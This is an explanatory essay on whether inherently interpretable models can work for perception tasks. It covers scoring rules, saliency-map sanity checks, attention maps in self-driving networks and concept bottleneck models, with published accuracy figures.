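# Clear-box learning systems for perception tasks: whether they can be built and what they cost

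## What is a clear-box model, and why is perception the hard case?

A clear-box model is a machine-learning system whose output people can explain by following its own computation. It is also called a glass-box, white-box or inherently interpretable model. Its opposite is a black-box model, where people can see the inputs and outputs but can't follow the computation between them. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a formula can be a black box because it is too complicated for a person to follow or because its owner keeps it secret. Complexity is the harder problem because publishing the formula doesn't make it any easier to follow.

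Clear-box models are common where the data come as a table of meaningful numbers, such as age, income or blood pressure. Perception tasks instead use raw sensor data, such as a camera image, a medical scan or driving video, in which no single number has a meaning of its own. Deep neural networks handle such data best, but they are black boxes, and researchers disagree about whether clear-box models could replace them and what trade-offs that would involve.

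### A loan and a photograph

*FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on an algorithm that learns short scoring rules, includes this rule for predicting whether a borrower will default. The data are 10,459 credit records from the credit-scoring company FICO.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Time since last credit inquiry is missing | −4 |
| Last credit inquiry under a month ago, or time missing | +2 |
| 12 or fewer satisfactory accounts | +2 |
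| External risk estimate of 70 or lower | +3 |
| External risk estimate of 79 or lower | +3 |

A lender adds up the points and looks up the risk of default for the total, which is 13.2% for 0 points, 50% for 5 and 86.8% for 10. For example, an applicant with an inquiry this month, twenty satisfactory accounts and a risk estimate of 75 gets 2 + 3 = 5 points, which means a 50% risk. With a risk estimate of 68, the same applicant would have 8 points and a 75.5% risk. The sum fully explains the prediction, so no separate explanation is needed.

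People can also dispute a rule like this. A missing inquiry date lowers the score by a net two points, which is odd enough that a loan officer might want to know how the dates went missing. Rudin describes a similar case in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes* (2023). Her team gave New York's power company a model that depended on the number of neutral cables. The company's staff objected that neutral cables did not belong in the model, and their objection led to the discovery of a flaw in the database.

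However, the rule is readable only down to its inputs. One of them, the "external risk estimate", is a score that somebody else calculated with a formula the table does not contain.

Suppose a network labels a photograph "Samoyed". Anyone with the file can print out every multiplication that led to the label, but the printout would not help them understand why the network produced it. The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output of a finished black-box model. The explanation may be a simpler formula fitted to imitate the network, or a saliency map, which shows the pixels that the method estimates mattered. It is faithful if it describes what actually determined the output, even if that was a bad reason for a wrong label. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the output was right or whether the explanation sounds sensible to an expert.

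### From pixels to an answer

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. One could write a loan-style rule over these numbers, such as "if the red value of pixel 40,012 is above 90, add two points." Anyone could read the rule, but it would be useless for recognising a dog, because if the dog were slightly further left in the image, each condition would test a different part of the dog or the lawn around it.

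LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning, illustrate the difficulty with Samoyeds, white dogs that look like wolves. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may differ at nearly every pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may differ at very few. A classifier must ignore the large differences between the two Samoyeds but respond to the small ones between the Samoyed and the wolf. A rule that multiplies each pixel's value by a weight and adds up the results can only divide the space of possible images with one flat cut, which cannot put both Samoyeds on one side and the wolf on the other.

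A deep network produces its output by computing intermediate quantities in successive layers. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, the first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights, adds the products and replaces any negative total with zero. A filter with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other gives large totals where bright meets dark, so it produces a map of edges. Pooling layers then merge neighbouring results, which makes small shifts in position matter less. The next filters run over these edge maps and respond to particular arrangements of edges. Later filters respond to parts of objects, and still later ones to whole objects.

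The layers before the last one turn the image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each possible answer, and the network picks the answer with the highest sum. In an example from LeCun and colleagues, a photograph of a Samoyed scores 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon" and 0.4 for "white wolf". The large part of the network that produces the features is called the backbone, and engineers often reuse one already trained on a big general dataset.

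That last layer has nearly the same form as the loan rule. It assigns points to each feature and adds them up, but the features have no names, unlike the items on the loan rule.

Nobody chose them, either. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs labelled images through the network, measures the error, calculates for every weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and nudges each weight in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this many times over what may be hundreds of millions of weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Researchers found the progression from edges to parts to objects by inspecting networks after training. Two researchers who visualised the filters of AlexNet,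 an early and famous image network, found edges in the first layers and "increasingly complex patterns" further in, which ordinary words can hardly describe more precisely.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's 2019 essay is the best-known argument for clear-box models. For high-stakes decisions, such as parole or a diagnosis, she wants people to stop explaining black boxes and instead build models that need no explanation.

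Rudin first argues that a post-hoc explanation is a second model, which must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box everywhere, users could replace the black box with it. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which. This argument works well against explanations that imitate the black box's output. It works less well against saliency maps, which don't try to reproduce the output, and Rudin has a separate objection to those.

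An explanation can match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model makes them. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history and leave out race. Race correlates with both, so a second model could use race to reproduce the predictions quite accurately. Anyone who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first rates prisoners as high-risk for being Black. Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own formula to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

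Rudin calls it a "myth" that a readable model must be less accurate. She cites a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which did about as well as COMPAS, with its 130-odd factors, on data from Broward County in Florida. But by Rudin's own account COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and its documentation suggests a formula that people could read if the owner published it. Matching it is therefore little evidence about complicated models. The 2018 FICO competition, which used the same credit data as the loan rule above, is more direct evidence. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, yet the readable models performed just as well, and one of them won a prize.

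Rudin makes this claim most firmly for structured data "with a good representation in terms of naturally meaningful features", where she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about the same once the data has been prepared properly. Her reason is that a finite dataset usually allows many different models that fit almost equally well. She calls these models a Rashomon set, and if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable one. This is a conjecture that such a model exists, not a method for finding it, and Rudin grants that the search can be computationally hard and need a lot of expert time.

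She is more careful about computer vision. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains there and that nobody has a clear definition of interpretability for images. The short rules that work so well for tabular data don't help with images, since "sparsity in pixel space does not make sense". She suggests copying the way experts explain pictures to each other, by pointing at a part and comparing it with something familiar. Her example is a network that compares patches of a new image with prototypes, which are stored patches from training images, and adds up the similarities. Such networks had so far been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from.

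Three years later Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, went further and wrote that many vision methods become much more interpretable without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. That claim is disputed. They also distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and acknowledge that the definition of interpretability differs between tables and raw data. I think this matters more than the accuracy figures. People can read all of the loan rule but only the final comparison in the prototype network, because the backbone that determines which patches count as similar is as opaque as before. If the two kinds of vision model score equally, that shows only that a partially interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one.

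Rudin and colleagues exempt advertising, and tasks where a person can check the result afterwards, from the need for interpretable models. They do not exempt self-driving cars. If a vision system fails and the car crashes, they argue, not knowing why is a problem, however reliable the car usually is. Rudin told Quanta Magazine that interpretable models are much harder to train and that high stakes justify the effort, though whether a project should make that effort at the outset is a separate question.

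### Why saliency maps did not settle the matter

Saliency maps are pictures meant to show what a black box used to reach its answer. If they were reliable, there would be much less reason to replace the black box. The simplest kind computes how much the score for the chosen class would change if each pixel changed slightly (the gradient), and shows large values as bright pixels. Grad-CAM does something similar at the last convolutional layer, which produces a coarse blob. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers, which produces a crisp, attractive image.

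Rudin objects that a map of which parts of an image influenced a model's output doesn't explain why the model gave that output. She prints two maps for one photograph of a husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the first map would be reassured about the model's reasoning.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested something more basic, whether the maps depended on the network at all. They took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet (a standard test of image classification with 1,000 classes), and replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output until no learned weights remained. At each stage they redrew the maps, including those for a picture of a bird. A map that reflects what the network has learned should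 change as the weights are replaced. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backpropagation, and a version of Grad-CAM combined with it, still showed the same bird when all the weights were random. In the maps from two other methods, the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird stayed visible.

In a second check, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. The networks did no better than guessing on new digits, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a zero's outline as supporting evidence. The researchers also ran an ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained network, and got pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. Their analysis of a one-layer network suggests that edges show up whatever the weights are, because pixels in a smooth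 area all produce the same pattern of activity, while pixels at an edge produce a different one.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as passing in full. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a map can pass both and still be uninformative. Some of the failures also need careful interpretation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because traces of the input image survive this kind of randomisation.

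Measuring faithfulness directly is also difficult. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) define a faithful map as one that highlights all the regions that substantially influence the output, and only those. They tested seven methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. For each method, they removed the patches its map ranked highest and measured the network's confidence. When they painted the patches black, average confidence during the removal was between 0.346 and 0.358 for maps drawn for a particular diagnosis and 0.355 for patches removed in random order, so the maps seemed no better than chance. When they instead blocked the same patches inside the network, average confidence was 0.512 for random removal and 0.336 for the two best methods. In their example of a malignant tumour, all of these maps highlighted the lesion, including those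 from methods that did poorly on the measurements. The ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere, because the study covered one task and the network was right on only 57% of test scans. Still, a hospital would have to choose a test before choosing a saliency method, because the result depends on the test.

### Four levels of readability

The loan rule is readable in every sense because people can see which facts it uses and how it combines them, it has no hidden layers, and its inputs have names. In an image network, a designer can achieve one of these kinds of readability without the others.

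1. *Where it looks.* People can see which regions of the input influence the output. The husky and the flute mark the limit of this: the region is known and its use is not.
2. *The last step of its decision.* People can read how the final features combine into an answer, as they can with a prototype network's weighted similarities. The backbone that produces the features stays closed.
3. *Every layer's computation.* People can trace the contribution of the input through each layer to the answer, because the designer has restricted what a layer may do. They may still be unable to put a name to the quantities they are tracing.
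4. *The meaning of what it has learned.* People can state what the features stand for, and check that they are right. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of trained networks, pursues this for models that already exist. Its methods can now extract millions of features from large language models, but Barez and colleagues treat it as an open question whether that amounts to a complete understanding.

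## Does showing where a driving network looks explain how it steers?

Some networks calculate how much weight to give each region of an image. An attention layer multiplies the features from each region by that region's weight before the rest of the network uses them, and a picture of the weights is called an attention map. Unlike a saliency map, an attention map shows values that the network used to produce its output, so it seems more likely to explain that output faithfully.

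In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) describe a network that predicts from dashcam video how a car should steer. They argued that the network's attention maps explain its behaviour without reducing its accuracy.

### From a camera frame to a steering command

The network takes frames from a camera behind the windscreen, each shrunk to 80 by 160 pixels. Five convolutional layers, based on an NVIDIA design, turn each frame into a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns. Each of the 200 cells holds a feature vector of 64 numbers for that part of the scene. Kim and Canny left out the usual pooling layers because pooling makes the locations of features less precise.

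A small layer then gives each cell i a score eᵢ, which depends on the cell's feature vector and on the network's memory of earlier frames. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(e₂₀₀)]

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. If there were only three cells, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

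The network multiplies the 64 numbers in each cell by the cell's weight. Earlier attention models then added the weighted vectors together, which tends to lose information about where each feature was in the image. Kim and Canny kept all 200 vectors side by side and found that this made the predictions more accurate. The weighted vectors go into a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. The recurrent network outputs 1 divided by the turning radius, which is 0 on a straight road and grows as the bend tightens. A standard formula converts that number into a steering angle, given the car's speed and dimensions.

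People can read the 200 weights for any frame, and in the published examples the high weights fall on lane markings, guardrails and vehicles ahead. But people can't read the five layers that produce the feature vectors or the recurrent network that turns those vectors into steering.

The weights are also less informative than the attention map makes them appear. The filter sizes imply that each cell can draw on a window of 61 by 61 pixels, more than a quarter of the frame, so a bright cell over a road sign may carry information about the car beside it. Later layers apply their own weights, so a cell with a small attention weight can still have a large effect on the steering. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so dark regions can still contribute, although Kim and Canny describe them as masked out. The steering may also depend on information in the network's memory about something no longer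 in the frame.

### Which highlighted regions matter

Kim and Canny knew that the raw maps included too much, because an attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter. Their example is foliage where road signs often stand, which the network has to process to rule out a sign. So they added what they call a causal filter.

1. The filter enlarges the 10-by-20 map to the size of the frame and smooths it.
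2. It scatters 500 points over the map, more densely where the weights are higher.
3. It groups points that lie close together in space and time into clusters, or "blobs", and drops the stragglers.
4. It draws an outline around each blob, sets every pixel inside to zero and runs the network again.
5. If the steering prediction gets worse, the blob stays on the map. If not, the filter deletes it.

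On video from Comma.ai, a driver-assistance company, 62% of the blobs on the raw maps were spurious, meaning they made no significant difference to the steering. On video from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley (HCE), 58% were spurious. The paper doesn't state how big a difference had to be to count as significant.

This is good evidence against trusting a raw attention map, but weaker evidence that the filtered map is right, because the filter tests one blob at a time. If the network can steer by the left or the right lane marking alone, hiding one changes nothing because the other is still there, so the filter could delete both.

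The test in step 4 is also about accuracy. Hiding a blob that pulls the steering the wrong way would improve the prediction, so a filter that keeps only blobs whose removal worsens the prediction would discard it. The map would then be less faithful because it would omit a blob that influences the output. Whether the filter keeps a blob may also depend on how it hides the blob, as in the breast-scan study.

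The attention layer only supplies candidate regions. The evidence that they matter comes from the filter, which is an experiment on the trained network. That experiment would work equally well on regions chosen by a saliency method or by hand.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The three datasets hold about 16 hours of video, or more than 1.2 million frames. Roughly seven hours come from Comma.ai, one from HCE and eight from Udacity, an online education company. Kim and Canny compared their network with two others without an attention layer. One passes the convolutional features to ordinary layers, as NVIDIA's network does, and the other passes them to a recurrent network. The figures are average steering-angle errors, in degrees, on test video. The ranges cover three settings of a training penalty that encourages attention to spread over more of the image.

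| Dataset | No attention, ordinary layers | No attention, recurrent network | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.44–2.56 |
| HCE | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18–1.25 |
| Udacity | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15–4.19 |

Attention made little difference to steering error, except on the smallest dataset, where it improved on the recurrent network. Gaps of a tenth of a degree are tiny compared with the standard deviation of the individual errors, which is above 3 degrees on Comma.ai and close to 5 on Udacity.

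But "error" here means the difference between the network's steering and what a human driver did in a recording. The network never drove a car. Each frame in a recording follows from the human's steering, so the network's mistakes can't move the car towards the kerb and expose the network to a view it has never seen. The results support the claim that attention doesn't increase error when a network imitates recorded steering, but they don't show whether it would make driving worse on the road.

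### NVIDIA's pictures of a network that did drive

NVIDIA's network, PilotNet, steered real cars. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that the best version by then averaged about 500 km on highways before a human had to take over. That version output a path instead of a steering angle. PilotNet has no attention layer, so NVIDIA's engineers needed a post-hoc method to see what it responded to.

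*VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) describes the method, which averages all the feature maps in each convolutional layer into one. Starting from the last layer, it enlarges the averaged map to the size of the one before, multiplies the two together and repeats this back to the input image. A pixel is bright only if every layer was active at that place. The calculation takes 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 24.6 for another method that gives similar pictures, so it can run live in a car.

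The pictures were useful for debugging. When a left lane marking vanished between two frames, the highlighting moved to the right marking. A filter that hides one blob at a time would miss this kind of redundancy. In a sharp turn where a test network was wrong by more than 20 degrees, the highlighting fell on a poor cue.

However, VisualBackProp stops at the last convolutional layer. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) points out that it ignores the fully connected layers, which turn features into an output, so it may not show what contributed to that output. If an engineer replaced the weights in those layers with random numbers, the car would steer nonsensically but the picture would stay the same. Guided Backpropagation had a similar problem in the saliency sanity checks.

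NVIDIA's better evidence again came from altering the input. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) shifted parts of 200 images sideways. Shifting only the highlighted regions changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. They first widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, so the test covered considerably more of the image than the pictures show, but it still shows that PilotNet was steering by things in or near those regions.

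### Reasons written by onlookers

Passengers who see a map of where the network looks still have to work out why it steers as it does. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to explain the reason in words. They built a dataset called BDD-X from 6,984 dashcam videos, covering 77 hours of driving and more than 26,000 labelled actions. Paid annotators imagined themselves as driving instructors and wrote down what each driver did and why, such as slowing down because the car was about to merge onto a busy highway.

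The system uses a controller with an attention layer to predict acceleration and changes of course, and a second network to write a sentence about them. In the version that did best, training penalised the writing network when its attention map differed from the controller's. In one clip, the controller put weight on a vehicle ahead, and this version wrote that the car in front was moving slowly. A version without the penalty missed the vehicle and wrote that the car was turning right.

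Linking the maps makes the explanation more likely to mention the right object, but it doesn't ensure that the stated reason is the controller's actual reason. The writing network learned from onlookers' guesses about human drivers, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, noting that nobody can collect the controller's own reasons to train on. When people judged explanations for 250 clips, they accepted 66.0% from the version with the penalty and 64.0% from the version without it, a difference of five clips. They accepted 62.4% from a third version, in which the writing network used the controller's map directly. The judges couldn't know what had determined the controller's output, so these ratings measure how plausible the explanations sound.

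Attention may not reduce accuracy by itself, but making its maps easier to read can. Diffuse maps are hard to read, so researchers in the same study added a training penalty that concentrates the attention weights on fewer regions. With no penalty, the average error was 2.29 m/s² for acceleration and 6.06 degrees for course. A moderate penalty raised these errors to 2.68 and 6.17, and the strongest raised them to 5.02 and 6.94.

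Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, found the same tension at Waymo. They worked with ChauffeurNet, which plans a car's path using a separate perception system's top-down drawing of the road and the objects on it. Ordinary attention produced vague maps and made the plans less accurate. They then passed the attended information through a narrow layer with room for only the most useful parts. The maps became much sparser, often picking out particular vehicles, and accuracy rose slightly above the original model's. This required sending the road layout to the planner by a second route that bypasses the attention map. The map can therefore help identify which vehicles affected the plan, but it only partly shows how the road layout did.

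### Is attention an explanation?

The main dispute about attention began with networks that process text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain an output, different weights should produce a different output. The paper examined a network that had judged a film review negative, with a high weight on the word "waste". With everything else held fixed, a different set of weights that favoured "was" gave the same output. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

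They also compared the ranking of words by attention with a ranking by gradient, which measures how much the output responds to small changes in each word. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, agreement averaged 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In simpler networks that process each word separately before attention, it was much higher, around 0.65 for both. This is probably because a recurrent network has already mixed the neighbouring words into each word's features, so a weight on "waste" applies to whatever the network has stored at that position. The overlapping 61-pixel windows in Kim and Canny's network create a similar problem.

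In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. No trained network had produced the alternative weights, and a separate set had to be found for every example. They also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to copy the original's outputs while using different attention. This worked, although the new weights could not differ from the original's as much as Jain and Wallace's had. To test whether the original weights held useful information, they put them into a simple network that processes one word at a time. In spotting diabetes in hospital notes, this network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.753 with the original weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503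 with weights from a network trained to use different attention. So trained attention does reflect which words are useful. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternatives they found should concern anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful account. They think whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account or a faithful one.

Their simplest test raises the most doubt about the driving work. They replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones and checked whether accuracy fell. On one news-sorting task it went from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it." Kim and Canny ran a similar comparison, using a recurrent network without attention. On Udacity that network had an error of 4.15 degrees, and the ones with attention had 4.15 to 4.19. Kim and Canny offer this as proof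 that adding the explanation did not reduce accuracy, but it also suggests that the weights contributed little to the steering they are supposed to explain. On HCE, attention cut the error from 1.57 to about 1.2 degrees, so there is more reason to treat the weights as an explanation there.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful importance scores would use attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose. But several saliency methods did poorly in the sanity checks, so switching to them doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For either kind of map, changing the input and measuring what happens gives more convincing evidence.

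### Tests on newer driving networks

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, ran such a test on more than 80,000 simulated traffic scenes. They used PlanT 2.0, a transformer, which is a network built largely from attention layers. Its input is a road map and a list of nearby objects with their positions, headings and types, so the researchers could delete a car from the list instead of painting a black patch over it. They counted an object as relevant if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s or moved the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average.

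PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight sets of attention weights in each, so there are 64 attention maps to combine into one. The researchers tried three ways of combining them, and none was reliable. On straight single-lane roads, adding the maps together found 98.3% of the relevant objects at the most inclusive setting. But even at the setting that gave the fewest false alarms, only 27.9% of the objects it singled out on these roads were relevant. On multi-lane roads and at intersections where two objects mattered, it found about half of them. In one scene, it highlighted a car ahead that was already leaving the intersection and missed the car crossing the vehicle's path.

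Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suspect that this comes from the training. PlanT 2.0 learned by imitating a program that sets its speed by the vehicle in front, so its attention tends to settle on that vehicle whether or not it affects the plan. Some of the false alarms may be artefacts of the test, since deleting one of two cars that both block the road may not change the plan, and smaller effects fall below the thresholds. These limits don't explain the missed objects, which did change the plan when they were deleted.

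A smaller experiment points the other way. In *VLG-Drive*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that works from camera images. They took the 5% of image cells with the most attention and replaced their features with an average. The planned path moved by 0.717 metres, compared with 0.066 for randomly chosen cells and 0.0009 for the cells with the least attention. The test covered only 12 scenes. It also replaced the features at the point where the attention weights apply, after other networks had processed the images, so it shows more clearly that the planner uses the features stored at those cells than which pixels those features came from.

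The two results are compatible. A region with a lot of attention can matter much more than a random one, while attention remains a poor guide to which particular car made the vehicle brake. Someone investigating a crash would need to know which car it was.

Work on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, has produced similarly mixed results. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), hiding the regions with the most attention cut accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding random regions cut it only to 77.7%. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, also found that hiding the most-attended patches reduced accuracy, by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points. But how sharply a model's attention was concentrated had almost no correlation with whether its answer was right, so a sharply focused map is no reason to trust the answer.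 *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating attention maps as qualitative pictures, not as faithful explanations.

### Where, but not what or why

Even a map that passed all of these tests would show only locations. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes vision-language models that attend to the correct part of an image but give it the wrong attribute in their text. A driving network could have the same fault, and its map could be bright over a traffic light whether its features encoded red or green.

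One of NVIDIA's own pictures shows a street with no painted lanes, with the parked cars highlighted. The engineers took this to mean that PilotNet uses parked cars to find the edge of the road, as a human driver might, but the picture would look the same if PilotNet steered away from them as obstacles. These two explanations could predict different steering where the parked cars run out. Sliding the cars sideways shows that they affect the steering, but not which explanation is right.

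## Can a network be made to decide through concepts that people have named?

Attention maps show which parts of an image a network attends to, but not which features it detects there. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design that makes the network output named facts about the image before its answer. One layer, called the concept bottleneck, has one unit for each concept on a list that people have written, such as "black wings" or "bone spurs", and all information must pass through those units to reach the output. If the design works, people can read which concepts the network detected and how they led to the answer.

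### A bird in three concepts

The model consists of two functions. The function g takes an image x and returns a score for each concept, usually between 0 and 1. The function f takes only those scores and returns the label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In practice, g is a backbone network with one layer resized to have one output per concept, and f can be as simple as a weighted sum.

Suppose a small model has to tell a crow from a red-winged blackbird, and training has produced these weights for f:

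| Concept | Weight for "crow" | Weight for "blackbird" |
|---|---|---|
| Black body | 2 | 2 |
| Red shoulder patch | −3 | 3 |
| Thick beak | 2 | −1 |

For a photograph of a blackbird with folded wings, g returns 0.9 for the black body, 0.1 for the red patch and 0.4 for the thick beak. The total is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.3 for "crow" and 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.7 for "blackbird", so the model outputs "crow".

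A birdwatcher who reads the scores can find the mistake without knowing the species, because she can recognise the sliver of red at the shoulder. She changes the score for red from 0.1 to 1 and runs f again. "Crow" drops to −0.4 and "blackbird" rises to 4.4, so the answer changes.

### Three ways to train it

Every training image needs a label y and a set of concept labels c. The joint loss adds up two kinds of error:

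loss = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises wrong concept scores. The number λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, the model turns into an ordinary black box whose bottleneck units need not mean anything. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes:

- *Independent.* Engineers train g on the concept labels and f on the true concepts. The two functions meet only when the model is in use.
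- *Sequential.* Engineers train g first and then train f on the scores that g predicts, so f can adjust to g's usual mistakes.
- *Joint.* Engineers train both at once on the loss above, so the concept scores themselves can shift to make the answers more accurate.

### What the bottleneck cost on birds and knees

The bird test used CUB-200, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The medical test used 36,369 knee X-rays. The model had to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3 through ten features that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing. Knee errors are root mean square errors on that scale.

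| Training | Birds misclassified | Knee error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Black box | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on the knee task, and the sequential model matched the black box with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The concept models did better than the black box when Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared in one kind of place during training and another in the test. The black box then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the concept models misclassified 48% to 50%.

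The bird model's f is a single layer of weights, like the one in the example. The knee model's f is a small three-layer network, so a radiologist can read the ten concept scores but can't easily follow how f combines them.

To simulate an expert's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, presumably because its f had learned from true concepts. But the corrections made the answers of a joint model with a very small λ slightly worse. Its f must have relied on information in the concept scores other than the named concepts.

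Correcting several groups of attributes also improved the bird models substantially, but the test was generous. The original attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers had cleaned them by majority vote. For example, if most photographs of crows were marked "black wings", every crow was given that label. A "corrected" attribute therefore came from a description of the species, and enough of these attributes together nearly identify it. Koh and colleagues replaced only attributes visible in the photograph and called the results optimistic. The knee results are better evidence because each X-ray had its own concept labels.

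### Concepts from language models

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many later designs get both the concepts and their labels from other AI models. A language model writes descriptions of each class from its name. An image-text model such as CLIP, which was trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, then scores how well each description fits an image. The "label-free" model of 2023 uses GPT-3 for the descriptions. One trained layer turns the backbone's features into concept scores, and another turns those scores into classes.

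LaBo, the method introduced in *Language in a Bottle* (2022), also works from written descriptions. Its top concepts for "badger" include "black-and-white striped fur", which a person could check against the photograph, but those for "water buffalo" include "heaviest living species of bovid", which no photograph shows. If CLIP gives that phrase a high score, it has probably matched the picture to the animal the phrase describes, which would make the concept little more than another name for the class.

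*Discover-then-Name* (2024) learns the concepts first and names them afterwards. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds CLIP's features from a few active units at a time, then gives each unit the best-fitting name from the 20,000 most common English words. The unit named "asleep" responds to sleeping animals of different species. Other methods pick the concept whose text features best match the image, subtract what it accounts for, and repeat with the remainder. In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), Nguyen, Ding and Vidal point out that this can return "vehicle" for a cat. Their method instead searches along the branches of a concept tree, from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat". It recovered the right concepts more often.

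ImageNet accuracy for these models varies widely. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) reached 81.56% with a recent backbone called Perception Encoder. They cite the original papers' figures of 83.97% for LaBo and 71.95% for the label-free model. A comparison made for Bi-ICE, another 2026 model, lists four concept models with CLIP backbones at between 62.6% and 72.0%, including LaBo at only 70.4%. Differences in backbone make these rankings hard to interpret, and *AnyBottle* (2026) cautions against comparing absolute accuracy across methods for this reason.

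Bi-ICE itself scored 76.4% with a much smaller backbone, ViT-S, and did about as well as, or slightly worse than, that backbone without a bottleneck. However, its 150 ImageNet concepts are lists of numbers that it learned without concept labels, so nobody had named them in advance.

Measuring how much a bottleneck reduces performance requires keeping the backbone fixed. Tapli and colleagues did this on ImageNet100, which has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and on Places365, a scene-recognition benchmark.

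| Backbone and test | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder, ImageNet100 | 96.56% | 93.56–96.14% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet100 | 91.30% | 85.56–90.12% |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 47.33% | 35.44% |

The ranges cover four image-text models used to score the concepts. With the best pairing, the bottleneck loses less than half a point, but on scenes it loses almost twelve.

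### Leakage

Suppose a crow scores 0.90 for "black body" and a blackbird 0.97. A person would read both scores as a yes, but f can multiply the small difference by a large weight and use it to separate the species. Information that passes through a concept unit without belonging to the concept is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify a person as male.

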